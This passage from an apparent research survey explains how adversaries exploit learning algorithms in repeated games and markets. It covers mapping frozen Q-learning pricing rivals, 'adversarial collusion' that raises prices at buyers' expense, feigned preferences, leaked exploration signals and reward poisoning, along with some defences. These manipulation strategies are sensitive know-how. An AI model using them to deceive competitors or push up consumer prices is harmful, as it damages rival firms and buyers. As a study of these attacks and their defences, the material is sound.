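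An adversary with good estimates of these boundaries should again aim slightly inside the region where the learner gives the reply the adversary wants, rather than at the edge, where the learner is indifferent. Aiming further inside lowers the adversary's payoff in every round, but the learner abandons the wrong replies sooner. With the best balance of these two effects, the adversary falls short of its Stackelberg total over T rounds by on the order of √(T·f(T)), where f(T) is the learner's regret bound. If f(T) is √T, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is about 1,000 times the payoff scale, ignoring constants. Zhang and colleagues show that this rate is essentially the best possible.

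They then give two update rules that let an adversary find the boundaries. One is any ascent rule, which shifts the learner's probabilities after each round towards whatever would have done better against the adversary's last mix. If both players have two actions, the adversary can search by bisection. It plays a mix, sees which way the learner's probabilities move, and halves the interval that contains the boundary. Ten steps locate the boundary to within a thousandth. It is an open question whether a similar search works against learners with more than two actions.

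The other is mirror ascent, a family that includes the softmax rule. A rival that knows the learning rate η can work out differences between the learner's profits from changes in its probabilities. In the earlier softmax example, where η was 0.05, one day's update raised the logarithm of the ratio between firm 1's probabilities of making 60 and 45 units from 0 to 0.5625. Dividing by 0.05 gives 11.25, the difference between the two profits, 180 and 168.75. By repeating this for each of its own quantities, the rival gets every difference it needs. The learner can add noise to its updates as protection, but the rival can average out the noise by probing more.

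Both methods assume the adversary sees the learner's probabilities. A competitor in a market usually sees only the action the learner drew from them, and the two theorems do not cover that case.

### Mapping a rival's prices

A rival that always answers the same prices in the same way is much easier to study. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, attacked pricing algorithms of this sort. In their model, two firms sell the same good, which costs them nothing to supply. They choose among 25 price levels between 0 and 1 and see each other's prices. The rival is a Q-learner, which keeps a table with a score for every possible next price, given the two current prices. It updates each score using the profit that follows plus a discounted estimate of later profits.

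Rocher and colleagues took three such algorithms from the literature, by Tesauro and Kephart (2002), Klein (2021) and Calvano and colleagues (2020), and trained each against a copy of itself. They then froze it. During the attack the rival still reacted to prices, but it no longer learned. The attacker started with no knowledge of the rival's table and proceeded as follows:

1. Treat each pair of current prices as a point on a map. There are 625 points.
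2. Visit a point and record the rival's next price. Because the rival is frozen, it will always make the same move from there.
3. Move on to a point not yet visited, taking the shortest known route if there is none within one step.
4. Once every reachable point is on the map, find the repeating cycle of prices with the highest average profit, go to it and stay on it.

In the table, the first profit in each pair is the rival's.

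| Rival | How buyers choose | Rival against its own copy | Attack for own profit | Attack for joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | All buy from the cheaper firm | 0.002, 0.003 | 0, 0.600 | 0.300, 0.300 |
| Klein | All buy from the cheaper firm, but fewer buy at high prices | 0.091, 0.091 | 0, 0.243 | 0.091, 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | The dearer firm keeps some buyers | 0.278, 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255, 0.255 |

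In the first market, the rival kept returning to a high price because of its table, and the attacker priced just below it and took every buyer, leaving the rival with nothing. Klein's algorithm also earned nothing. The Calvano rival earned more because its buyers cared less about price, but it still earned 18 per cent less than it had against a copy of itself.

The attacker needed at most 1,753, 1,464 and 1,562 rounds to map the three rivals completely, in the order of the table. Rocher and colleagues note that some Amazon sellers' algorithms change prices hundreds to thousands of times a day, so mapping one might take only days. The map grows quickly with the number of firms, though, and has 15,625 points with two frozen rivals. Against two rivals, the attacker still earned between 0.238 and 0.280, more than either rival in all three markets.

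The rival's owner may notice the loss and retrain the algorithm. Rocher and colleagues simulated ten successive episodes in which the rival retrained and the attacker mapped it again, in turn. Against the Tesauro and Kephart algorithm, the attacker did well for three episodes, then both firms earned nothing. The other two rivals recovered some profit each time they retrained but lost it again in the next attack, and profits tended to fall for both attacker and rival.

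The attacker has the advantage in this contest because it needs fewer than 2,000 rounds to learn the rival's reactions again, while the original training ran for 20,000 rounds in one case and up to 10 million in another. The experiment does not cover a rival that keeps learning throughout, whose reactions would change while the attacker was still learning them.

The attacker can also try to avoid provoking a response. In one variant, it had to keep the rival's profit within 0.04 of its pre-attack level. Against the Calvano rival, the attacker still earned 0.360, almost as much as without the restriction, but against Klein's algorithm the restriction reduced its profit from 0.243 to 0.186.

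### Adversarial collusion

The attacker can also keep the rival's owner from intervening by raising the rival's profit. It draws the same map but looks for the cycle that maximises the average of the two firms' profits, estimating the rival's profit by assuming that both firms face the same costs and demand. Rocher and colleagues call this adversarial collusion. One firm brings about high prices without an agreement or the other firm's knowledge, so competition law may not cover it. Whatever the starting prices, the attacker found the best joint cycle within 420 rounds against the Tesauro and Kephart algorithm, 438 against Klein's and 1,451 against Calvano's.

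Buyers pay for the extra profit. When Rocher and colleagues rescale the Calvano market to hotel rooms that cost €50 to provide, both firms charge €83 under adversarial collusion.

The experiment shows that one firm can produce a collusive outcome by itself, and Rocher and colleagues stress that joint profits exceed those of a competitive market. But in two of the three markets, joint profits were just as high without an attacker. Two copies of Klein's algorithm earn 0.091 each, and two copies of Calvano's average about 0.255, the same as under adversarial collusion. The attacker makes a large difference only in the Tesauro and Kephart market, where each firm's profit rises from almost nothing to 0.300.

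### Feigned preferences

An opponent that knows someone is studying it can distort the results. Learner 2 did this in the counterexample above by behaving as learner 1 would. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*. In their setting, a leader wants to commit to its best strategy but does not know the payoffs of the follower, its adversary, so it learns them by watching how the follower replies.

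In their example, the leader plays Top or Bottom and earns 1 if it plays Top and the follower plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The follower earns a fixed amount, say 0.1, from Right. From Left, it earns 1 if the leader plays Bottom and 0 if the leader plays Top. An honest follower therefore plays Left as long as the leader plays Bottom at least 10 per cent of the time. The leader learns this and plays Top 90 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.9 on average while the follower earns 0.1.

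Now the follower acts as if Right were worth 0.99. It plays Left only if the leader plays Bottom 99 per cent of the time. The leader learns to do so and earns 0.01, and the follower earns 0.99.

The follower cannot push the leader below its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself. Birmpas and colleagues show that if the leader sees only the follower's replies, the follower can induce any outcome that gives the leader at least this amount, by threatening to make every alternative worse for the leader. In the example the maximin payoff is zero, so the leader has no protection. A follower that knows the leader's payoffs can compute in polynomial time which preferences are best to feign.

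A follower can manipulate a leader even if the leader runs no special procedure for learning payoffs. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a leader that is an ordinary no-regret learner and sees only its own rewards. If the follower fixes its reply to each of the leader's actions in advance, the leader converges to the action that gives it the highest reward against those replies. The follower can therefore choose replies that lead the leader to the action the follower prefers.

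A leader that expects deception can sometimes remove the motive for it. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, describe a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. The ranger earns 1 for catching the poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 whenever the poacher succeeds. (In their table the last figure holds for area 1 and for a patrol that misses an attack on area 2.) The poacher loses 1 if caught. Depending on black-market prices, a successful attack brings one of two sets of rewards, each equally likely:

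- **Type A:** 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2.
- **Type B:** 1 in either area.

Against type A, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives the ranger 0.5 and the poacher 0. Against type B, an even split is best, and the ranger earns 0. A type A poacher therefore gains by behaving like type B, because the ranger then splits the patrols evenly and the poacher earns 1 by attacking area 1.

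The ranger can counter this deception by tilting the even split very slightly towards area 1, so that type B prefers to attack area 2. This lowers the ranger's payoff against type B by only 0.005. But a type A poacher that wants to pass as type B must now also attack area 2, where it loses a third on average, so it does better to behave honestly. The ranger averages 0.2475 across the two types, compared with 0 if it ignores the deception.

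This remedy requires the ranger to know in advance which types of poacher exist. Gan and colleagues prove that even with this knowledge, no efficient algorithm can in general come close to the best policy unless P = NP. They also point out that deception can help both sides. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower that pretends to prefer mutual cooperation persuades the leader to commit to cooperating, so each loses 1 instead of 2.

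### Misreporting to one's own agent

A follower that feigns preferences by hand needs discipline, since it must keep giving replies that are bad for it in the short run. Software can do this for its owner. In many markets, users enter their costs or valuations into a learning agent that plays for them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that users can gain by entering false figures.

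Their analysis covers the two-firm market described at the start. If both firms use no-regret agents, average play converges to the Nash equilibrium of the game with the declared costs. Each firm's true cost is 1 per unit. If firm 1 tells its agent production is free, the agents settle at about 73 units for firm 1 and 53 for firm 2, instead of 60 each. Applying Kolumbus and Nisan's formulas to this market gives the following profits at true costs, with firm 1's first.

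| | Firm 2 declares a cost of 1 | Firm 2 declares a cost of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 declares a cost of 1 | 180, 180 | 142, 196 |
| Firm 1 declares a cost of 0 | 196, 142 | 156, 156 |

Each firm gains by understating its cost, whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both do it. Buyers benefit because total output rises from 120 to 133 units. Kolumbus and Nisan's example has the same structure. A firm that misreports alone raises its profit from 1/36 to 1/32, but if both firms choose their best misreports, each earns only 1/50.

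The false report works as a commitment, because an agent working with a declared cost of zero has no reason to reduce its output after the rival has reduced its own. To reach the full Stackelberg profit of 202.5, firm 1 would have to declare a cost of −1.25, as if it received a subsidy for each unit.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove a more general result for games where one player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. That player gains by misreporting to its own agent if its Stackelberg outcome differs from the honest equilibrium and the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. In a companion paper, they find the same incentive in second-price auctions, where truthful bidding is normally the best policy, but find that users prefer to report truthfully to their agents in first-price auctions, where people normally shade their bids.

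An outsider who watches such a market learns the declared costs, not the real ones. Anyone who estimates a rival's payoffs from its agent's behaviour may therefore reach the estimates the rival wanted to spread.

### Deceiving a learner through its record of past play

An adversary can also mislead a learner without pretending to have different payoffs, if the learner uses past moves to predict future ones. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) models this with count-based learners, whose next move depends only on how often the adversary has played each action, either since the start or in the last m rounds. The paper defines the deception bonus as how much more the adversary earns from its best sequence of moves than its Stackelberg value.

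The main example uses the learner from the Up/Down calculation, which always plays the action with the highest running total. In one small game, the adversary chooses a or b. The learner gains 1 by matching that choice and loses 1 by failing to match, and the adversary gets the opposite. A third option gives the learner a tiny amount and the adversary nothing. Suppose the adversary alternates b, a, b, a. After every second round, it has played a and b equally often, so the learner takes the third option in the next round. In the rounds between, the adversary has played b once more than a, so the learner plays b while the adversary plays a, and the adversary gains 1. The adversary earns about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, although the game's Stackelberg value is 0.

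The bonus varies greatly between games. Ahmadi and colleagues computed it for games with random payoffs, using 500 trials for each setting. It was substantial in zero-sum games and grew with the number of actions, but stayed small when the two players' payoffs were independent. Much of the gain in zero-sum games probably comes from the learner being deterministic, and so completely predictable. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) also finds that deception benefits the adversary only in some games. In that paper, the adversary first rewards one action of a bandit learner to raise its average payoff, then switches to a strategy against which that action is a poor reply. This method provably beats the Stackelberg value only if the game's payoffs meet stated conditions.

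Ahmadi and colleagues study an adversary that does not know which rule the learner uses but has a list of n candidates, each with a memory of m rounds. For each candidate, the adversary computes a sequence of 2m moves, in which the first half fills the learner's memory and the second half collects the reward. It then treats the choice among these sequences as a bandit problem, trying them all and gradually favouring those that earn more. Over T rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, this earns at least half of what the best plan against the true rule would earn, minus a term of order √(nmT) + m. With four candidates, a memory of 10 and 100,000 rounds, that term is about 2,000, ignoring constants. The guarantee requires a blank action that gives both players a payoff of zero, which the adversary can use to clear the learner's memory.

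Planning against a learner can be hard even when its rule is known. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the learner plays the best action against the full record of past play, finding a plan within any constant factor of the best one is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. Planning is easy in zero-sum games against learners with vanishing regret, but this deterministic learner has no such guarantee. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the problem remains hard when payoffs are whole numbers that are small relative to the number of rounds. They can compute the best plan exactly when there are few actions or the learner has a short memory.

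### Predictions about the opponent

An adversary might skip some of this probing by training a model to predict its opponent. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two kinds of prediction, a simulator of the learner and an estimate of its payoffs. They measure a prediction's quality by how much the adversary would lose by acting on it, so errors that don't change the chosen strategy don't count against it.

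Against some mean-based learners, an adversary without a simulator needs exponentially many rounds in the number of its own actions to approach its Stackelberg value. Handina and colleagues prove that an adversary with an accurate simulator needs only polynomially many, even counting the rounds played against the simulator. The accuracy requirement is demanding, because the simulator must itself have low regret from early on and must lead to nearly the right strategy.

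If the adversary cannot trust its prediction of how the learner will respond, it has to test that prediction. In a game with two actions each, suppose that the learner gives the reply the adversary wants only when the adversary plays Top at least two-thirds of the time. The adversary's payoff is 0 from Top. From Bottom, it is 1 if the learner gives that reply and −10 otherwise. If the adversary acts on a predicted threshold of 0.7, it earns an average of 0.3 a round, slightly less than the 0.33 it could earn at the true threshold. If it acts on a prediction of 0.6, the learner doesn't give the wanted reply and the adversary loses an average of 4 a round. The adversary can check the prediction of 0.7 by playing Top 65 per cent of the time for a while and then 75 per cent. If the learner's replies differ, the threshold lies in between.

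This check works in two-by-two games against a learner that keeps its regret low over every long enough stretch. Handina and colleagues prove that it does not extend to all larger games. No method for larger games can guarantee, against every no-regret learner, that the adversary gets both a payoff near the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and low regret of its own when the prediction is bad. In some games, confirming a prediction takes about as many rounds as finding the strategy without a prediction. If the two sides have 25 actions each and the learner keeps its regret low over stretches of 100 rounds, confirming the prediction takes on the order of 62,500 rounds.

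The adversary can still get a weaker guarantee if it knows how long those stretches are and how much regret the learner tolerates in them. It can try the prediction, check the results and fall back on ordinary learning if they are poor. It then earns at least as much as in some approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, and more against some learners. Handina and colleagues tested this in a simulated contest between park rangers and elephant poachers. The rangers gained from a correct payoff prediction and reverted to safer play when the prediction was wrong.

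Learners can also prepare for unknown adversaries. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) assumes that the learner knows its own payoffs and has a list of possible adversaries with a probability for each. If either the game or the list is small, the learner can efficiently construct the learning algorithm that earns it the most on average. It can efficiently construct the best algorithm for the worst adversary on the list even if both are large.

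## Exploiting a learner's random exploration

The adversaries described so far react to what the learner did in earlier rounds. An adversary that also gets a hint of the learner's current random draw before choosing its own action can do more damage with less knowledge. Tang and colleagues analyse this case in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*. Their adversary copies part of the learner's exploration signal into its own action, which makes the learner misjudge which direction pays better. It does not need to know the learner's payoffs, and it never alters the profits the learner records.

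### Copying the coin toss

Suppose firm 1 in the two-firm market follows the coin-toss rule described earlier, with z = +1 for heads, z = −1 for tails and a slope estimate of ûz/δ. Both firms' base outputs are at the Nash equilibrium of 60, where the true slope is zero, and δ is 4. Suppose also that firm 2 learns the result of the toss in time to move its output half as far in the same direction.

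| | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Firm 1 earns | Firm 1's slope estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak, heads | 64 | 60 | 179.2 | +44.8 |
| No leak, tails | 56 | 60 | 179.2 | −44.8 |
| Leak, heads | 64 | 62 | 172.8 | +43.2 |
| Leak, tails | 56 | 58 | 184.8 | −46.2 |

The two estimates should average zero, and they do without the leak, but with it they average −1.5. Firm 1 therefore concludes that an extra unit would cost it 1.5, and cuts its output. This is omitted-variable bias, because firm 1 attributes the whole price drop to its own extra units when firm 2 caused part of it.

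To get the general formula, let s be the signal that firm 2 receives. Firm 2 tosses its own coin z₂ as usual but also adds cδs to its output, where c is a gain that it chooses. For small δ, firm 1's profit is approximately

û ≈ u₁ + δz·∂u₁/∂x₁ + (δz₂ + cδs)·∂u₁/∂x₂.

Firm 1 multiplies this by z/δ. Over many tosses the u₁ term averages out because z is zero on average, and the z₂ term averages out because the two coins are independent. Since z² is always 1, what remains is

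average estimate ≈ ∂u₁/∂x₁ + c·ρ·∂u₁/∂x₂,

where ρ is the average of z times s. The added term is the gain, times the correlation between signal and coin, times the effect of firm 2's output on firm 1's profit. (Strictly, ρ is a covariance. It equals the correlation if s is also +1 or −1 with equal probability.)

A tip-off that predicts the coin correctly three times in four has ρ = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the signal arrives on only half the days, ρ halves. Noise in the signal that is unrelated to the coin does not change ρ. The approximation error is of order δ, as it is for honest learners, but the added term does not shrink with δ, so firm 1 cannot protect itself by exploring in smaller steps. Firm 2's slope estimate stays correct on average, up to the usual small error, because it uses z₂, which is independent of everything that leaked.

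### The deceptive Nash equilibrium

Write κ for the gain times the correlation. In this market, each extra unit from firm 2 costs firm 1 0.05x₁, so firm 1 stops adjusting when

9 − 0.1x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 0.05κx₁ = 0.

Firm 2 still learns its true best response, 90 − x₁/2. Solving the two equations gives x₁ = 180/(3 + 2κ). With κ = 0.5, firm 1 makes 45 units and firm 2 makes 67.5. Tang and colleagues call such a point a deceptive Nash equilibrium. The deceiver plays a true best response, while the victim plays what is a best response only according to its distorted estimate.

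| κ | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Firm 1 (victim) earns | Firm 2 (deceiver) earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 90 | 45 | 202.5 | 101.25 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 180 | 180 |
| 0.25 | 51.4 | 64.3 | 165.3 | 206.6 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 67.5 | 151.9 | 227.8 |
| 0.9 | 37.5 | 71.25 | 133.6 | 253.8 |

Firm 2 cuts its base output by half a unit for every unit firm 1 adds. Setting κ = −0.5 matches this reaction and makes firm 1 the Stackelberg leader. With κ = 0.5, firm 1 behaves as if firm 2 would add half a unit instead, so a deceiver that copies the signal with the wrong sign hurts itself.

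### Why the deceiver can beat the Stackelberg profit

Firm 2 could earn its Stackelberg value of 202.5 by committing to 90 units, but deception earns it more once κ exceeds about 0.21. This is possible because the Stackelberg value assumes that the learner settles on a best response, and the deceived firm does not. The deceived firm's best response to 67.5 units is 56.25, which would earn it 158.2 a day instead of 151.9. Its regret therefore grows by at least 6.3 a day, whereas the learner in the Up/Down game ended with no regret.

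This does not contradict the theorems on no-regret learning, which assume that the learner's current draw is private. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) states the standard definition, in which an adaptive adversary's choice in round t may depend on the learner's actions only up to round t − 1. Firm 2's choice, however, depends on the coin toss in round t. Guarantees of low swap regret depend on the same assumption, so using one of these stronger algorithms does not automatically protect the learner.

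### When deception works

Tang and colleagues prove their results for strongly monotone games with smooth payoffs. The gain has to satisfy

|c|·‖Γ‖·L < γ.

Γ is the matrix version of ρ, needed when actions are lists of numbers, and γ measures how strongly the honest game pulls play towards equilibrium. L is an upper bound on how quickly the deceiver's marginal effect on the victim changes as the actions change. In the two-firm market, γ and L are both 0.05, so κ must lie between −1 and 1.

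Within this limit there is exactly one deceptive Nash equilibrium. With suitably shrinking steps, the expected squared distance between it and the players' base actions after k rounds is at most

M/(δ²k) + Rδ²,

where M and R are constants. With δ fixed, play reaches only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and a smaller δ makes that neighbourhood smaller but takes longer to reach it. Halving the target for the squared error requires about four times as many rounds. Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff (2021), in *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games*, had proved the same rate for honest players under stricter smoothness conditions, which improved on the slower rate that Bravo and colleagues gave for this kind of rule. Since the rate is the same with and without deception, a victim cannot expect slow convergence to warn it.

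The limit on the gain is sufficient but not always necessary. In the two-firm market, a positive κ strengthens the pull towards equilibrium, so a unique equilibrium exists however large κ is. As κ grows, firm 1's output falls towards zero and firm 2's profit rises towards the monopoly level of 405. But a large gain also worsens the bounds on speed and accuracy and makes firm 2's daily output swing widely, and those swings have to fit within its permitted range.

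If the honest equilibrium is not at the edge of the permitted range and the added term is not zero there, deception moves the equilibrium, and each small gain leads to a different outcome. If the term is zero there, deception does not move the equilibrium. A two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium away from the edge is therefore immune, because the rival is already doing as much harm as it can and a slight change in its action has no first-order effect on the victim.

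The deceiver can profit only if the victim's action also affects the deceiver's payoff at the honest equilibrium. When each player chooses a single number, these conditions are enough for some small gain of the right sign to raise the deceiver's profit. When players choose lists of numbers, the shift must also be in a direction that affects the deceiver's payoff.

Tang and colleagues simulated a game in which two players divide their demand between two shared resources and each pays more for a resource the other is using. Player 2 intercepted player 1's exploration signal in 75 per cent of rounds, with some distortion and noise, and copied it with a gain of 0.8, so κ was 0.6. Averaged over 300 runs, play approached the predicted deceptive equilibrium. Player 1 cut its demand for the two resources from 0.67 and 2 units to about 0.48 and 1.44. Player 2's cost fell by about 1.15, from −8.11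 (a negative cost is a net benefit), and by the paper's formulas player 1's cost rose by about 0.8. The simulated leak was built to meet the theorem's assumptions, so the runs confirm the mathematics but do not show how well deception works when the leak's quality drifts.

### What earlier versions had to know

The idea began with learners whose exploration was not random. Tang, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, studied players that vary their actions along sine waves, each with its own frequency. Each player multiplies its payoff by its own wave to estimate the payoff's slope. The deceiver adds the victim's wave to its own action. It needs to know only the victim's frequency, because all players use waves of the same height. If it misjudges the wave's timing, the effect is multiplied by the cosine of the error, so an error of 60 degrees halves the effect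 and one of 90 degrees removes it.

The deceiver in this version also finds the right gain automatically, by adjusting it until its own profit reaches a set target. In one example, two firms with unit costs of 30 compete on price for a fixed total of 100 sales, and buyers prefer firm 1. At the Nash equilibrium, the firms charge about 43 and 37 and earn 889 and 222. When firm 2 deceives firm 1 with a profit target of 1,000, the prices rise to about 58 and 44. Firm 2's price rises whenever firm 1 tests a higher one, so firm 1 loses fewer customers in its tests than it would if only its own price rose. Firm 1 therefore overcharges, and its profit falls to about 828.

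Firm 1 would have been better off if the deceiver had chosen a more modest target. For any target between 222 and about 889, both firms earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, at buyers' expense. The same happens when the two firms deceive each other. In a simulation with targets of 1,200 and 1,800, both firms reached their targets, and the model's equations put the corresponding prices at about 70 and 56. Deception hurts the victim more easily in the quantity-setting market because the deceiver expands its output when the victim cuts back.

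Tang, Javed and colleagues also conclude that a deceiver in this price-setting market can reach any profit it likes, but this is true only in the equations. To earn more than 2,000 in profit, firm 2 would have to sell more than the 100 units that buyers want in total, and firm 1's sales would be negative.

Two 2025 papers relaxed some of the earlier assumptions. Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs*, replaced the sine waves with random signals. Instead of just a frequency, the deceiver must then know the size of the victim's perturbations and the function that generates them, and must measure the victim's random signal as it happens. In their example, the deceiver lowers its cost from 0.5 to −2, while the victim's cost rises from −1 to about −0.06.

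Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems*, returned to sine waves but allowed any number of firms. The waves can differ in height, so the deceiver must know both the frequency and the height of the victim's wave. The victim acts as if the deceiver's product were less appealing than it is, and a deceiver with a more desirable product has more influence. In their three-firm example, firm 1 deceives firm 3 to try to earn a profit of 1,200. The published calculation uses a coefficient of 2.18 for firm 3, but the paper's demand formula gives 1.93. With the correct figure, firm 3's price rises from about 55 to 62 and all three firms earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, with the largest gain going to firm 2, which takes no part in the deception.

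The 2026 version requires much less precision. The deceiver's signal can be noisy, distorted and intermittent, as long as it has a stable correlation with the victim's current draw.

### How realistic is a same-round leak?

None of these four papers shows a leak in a real system. The 2025 paper on random signals leaves open how a deceiver would obtain its measurements. It would be difficult to steal a new random number from a competitor's server every round and use it before the round ends. An intruder with that much access could probably do more harm in other ways.

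As Tang and colleagues point out, the deceiver can use a noisy view of the victim's action in place of the random number itself, because the exploration signal is the difference between that action and the victim's base action. This makes a competitor who only reads public prices and reacts quickly a more plausible deceiver than a spy. Suppose an online seller tests each price for an hour and a rival's software matches half of any change after six minutes. The rival's price then moves with the test for 90 per cent of the hour, which has about the same effect as a κ of 0.45.

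Research on ordinary pricing software supports this. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, report that Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) found two causes of prices above the competitive level among sellers that ignore their rivals' prices: correlated exploration and a difference in how quickly the sellers' algorithms respond.

Price tests can also become correlated without a deceiver. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, list several ways this can happen. Marketplaces limit how often software may update prices, which pushes sellers to update in batches at the same times. Shared repricing services send out many clients' changes together, and some repricing tools on Amazon reset prices at night. Common timing creates the bias only if the sellers' price changes also tend to go in the same direction.

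When they do, Light and Wang show that under suitable conditions on demand, sellers converge to a conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each seller sets its price as if its rivals' prices would change in a fixed ratio to its own. For sellers that see only their own prices and sales, this ratio plays the same role as κ, although no seller is deceiving the others. Positive correlation raises prices in typical markets, but it can push them below the Nash level if small sellers watch one dominant seller.

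The bias can develop even when firms explore independently. Baek and colleagues study firms that post independent random prices for a while and then repeatedly fit a demand curve to their whole history, leaving out rivals' prices. If the firms start with similar average prices on the same side of the Nash price, their later prices move together, and each firm underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price. In the limiting case where the firms share the same average starting price and explore very little around it, their prices rise to the monopoly price if that average is below the Nash price. Simulations fitted to Boston-area apartment rents also produced prices above the Nash level. An investigator who finds high prices and correlated price changes therefore cannot infer that one firm has been tracking another's exploration.

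### Keeping exploration private

All three of the countermeasures that Tang and colleagues simulated work by removing the same-round correlation:

- **Delay:** the deceiver receives each signal one round late.
- **Random sign changes:** after the leak, the victim privately flips the sign of its draw with probability one half.
- **Resampling:** the victim discards the leaked draw and makes a new one.

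In each case the leaked signal no longer predicts the victim's perturbation, so ρ is zero, and play returned to near the honest equilibrium. The victim loses nothing by flipping or resampling, because the new perturbation has the same distribution as the old one.

These two defences protect the victim when its random draw leaks before it acts. They don't help against a rival that watches the action itself. Only delay helps against a rival that quickly matches prices. A marketplace could impose a delay by collecting all sellers' prices, publishing them at the same moment, and keeping them fixed until every seller has measured its sales.

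A victim that can see its rival's actions can also account for them in its estimates. Light and Wang prove that the bias disappears if each seller observes all its rivals' prices and includes them in its demand estimate. In the coin-toss example, firm 1 would estimate the effects of its own output and firm 2's output separately. This works only if firm 2's output also varies for other reasons, such as its own coin toss. If firm 2 only copied firm 1's signal, the two outputs would always move together and firm 1 could not tell their effects apart.

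Changing the victim's payoffs can also protect it. In an example from Tang, Javed and colleagues, altering one term of the victim's cost makes it immune without moving the Nash equilibrium. In the two-firm market, a contract could do this by paying firm 1 a fee of 3 for every unit firm 2 makes, which at the equilibrium of 60 units each exactly offsets the harm to firm 1 from firm 2's extra output. But firm 1 would need to know the equilibrium to set the right fee, and it is using a learning algorithm because it doesn't know the equilibrium.

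## Corrupting the payoffs a learner sees

An adversary can also falsify the payoffs a learner sees, which researchers call poisoning. Payoffs reach the learner through some channel, such as a sales report, a payment system or customer ratings, and anyone who controls that channel can control what the learner learns. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to mislead a platform's ranking system. Researchers measure an attack by its corruption budget, the total size of the changes over the whole interaction. They usually consider the budget small if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average change per round shrinks towards zero.

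Yao and colleagues prove that an adversary can move every player's equilibrium at this low cost by falsifying the reports of a single player.

### One firm's false profits

If the reports firm 1 sees in the two-firm market understate its profit by 1 for every unit it makes, firm 1 behaves as if its unit cost were 2 instead of 1. Its best response falls from 90 − x₂/2 to 80 − x₂/2, so it produces less and firm 2 produces more. But the adversary must keep falsifying the reports forever. Firm 1 ends up making 46.7 units, so the adversary must hide 46.7 of profit every day, or about 467,000 over 10,000 days.

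The attack designed by Yao and colleagues has the same effect on behaviour without the permanent cost. The adversary chooses a shift d and replaces the victim's payoff u₁ with

ũ₁(x₁, x₂) = u₁(x₁ + d, x₂) + Δ(x₂).

The first term slides the victim's profit curve sideways, so that it peaks d units below the true best response. The second term raises or lowers the whole curve. It does not depend on x₁, so it has no effect on which quantity looks best. If B is the victim's true best response to x₂, the adversary sets

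Δ(x₂) = u₁(B − d, x₂) − u₁(B, x₂).

With this choice, the false payoff curve crosses the true one at the false peak, so a victim that plays its false best response sees its true payoff.

In the two-firm market with d = 10, Δ is −5 and the change to the reported profit works out as

ũ₁ − u₁ = (80 − x₂/2) − x₁.

This is the negative of the victim's distance from its false best response. In effect, the adversary charges firm 1 a tax of 1 per unit and pays back a rebate that depends only on firm 2's output. The table shows the result when firm 2 makes 60 units.

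| Firm 1 makes | True profit | Change | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | +10 | 170 |
| 50 | 175 | 0 | 175 |
| 60 | 180 | −10 | 170 |
| 70 | 175 | −20 | 155 |

Firm 1 concludes that 50 units is best and cuts its output. Firm 2 responds by expanding, which lowers firm 1's false best response further. Play settles at 46.7 units for firm 1 and 66.7 for firm 2. The price rises from 4 to 4.33, and firm 2 earns about 222, compared with 180 at the honest equilibrium and a Stackelberg value of 202.5. Firm 1 earns 155.6, and its reports now show the same figure, so an audit at this point would find no error. The reports would be wrong again only if firm 1 changed its output. At its true best response of 56.7 units, it would earn 160.6, but the report would show 150.6.

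Larger shifts do more damage. With d = 45, firm 1 stops producing and firm 2 earns the monopoly profit of 405. A negative shift helps the victim. With d = −10, the outcome is the same as when firm 1 tells its own agent that production is free.

An adversary that can falsify several players' reports has more control. Yao and colleagues show that in Cournot markets it can move the equilibrium in any direction if it can falsify every firm's reports. In the two-firm market, a shift of 22.5 for each firm would lead both to the collusive output of 45 units, again with changes that fade to zero.

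### The corruption budget

The total corruption depends on how quickly the learners settle. Yao and colleagues prove that if, without an attack, the learners' expected squared distance from equilibrium after T rounds shrinks as T^(−2α), then the expected corruption over those T rounds is at most a constant times T^(1−2α/3). For the rule of Lin and colleagues, the fastest known, α is 1/4 and the bound grows as T^(5/6). For the older rule of Bravo and colleagues, α is 1/6 and the bound grows as T^(8/9). Ignoring constants, the two bounds are about 2,150 and 3,600 over 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the first is 100,000, or 0.1 per round.

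The proof first shows that the falsified game is still strongly monotone, so learners that would have converged to the honest equilibrium converge to the false one at the same rate. It then shows that the change to the payoffs in each round is at most proportional to the distance between actual play and the false equilibrium, so the change shrinks as play converges.

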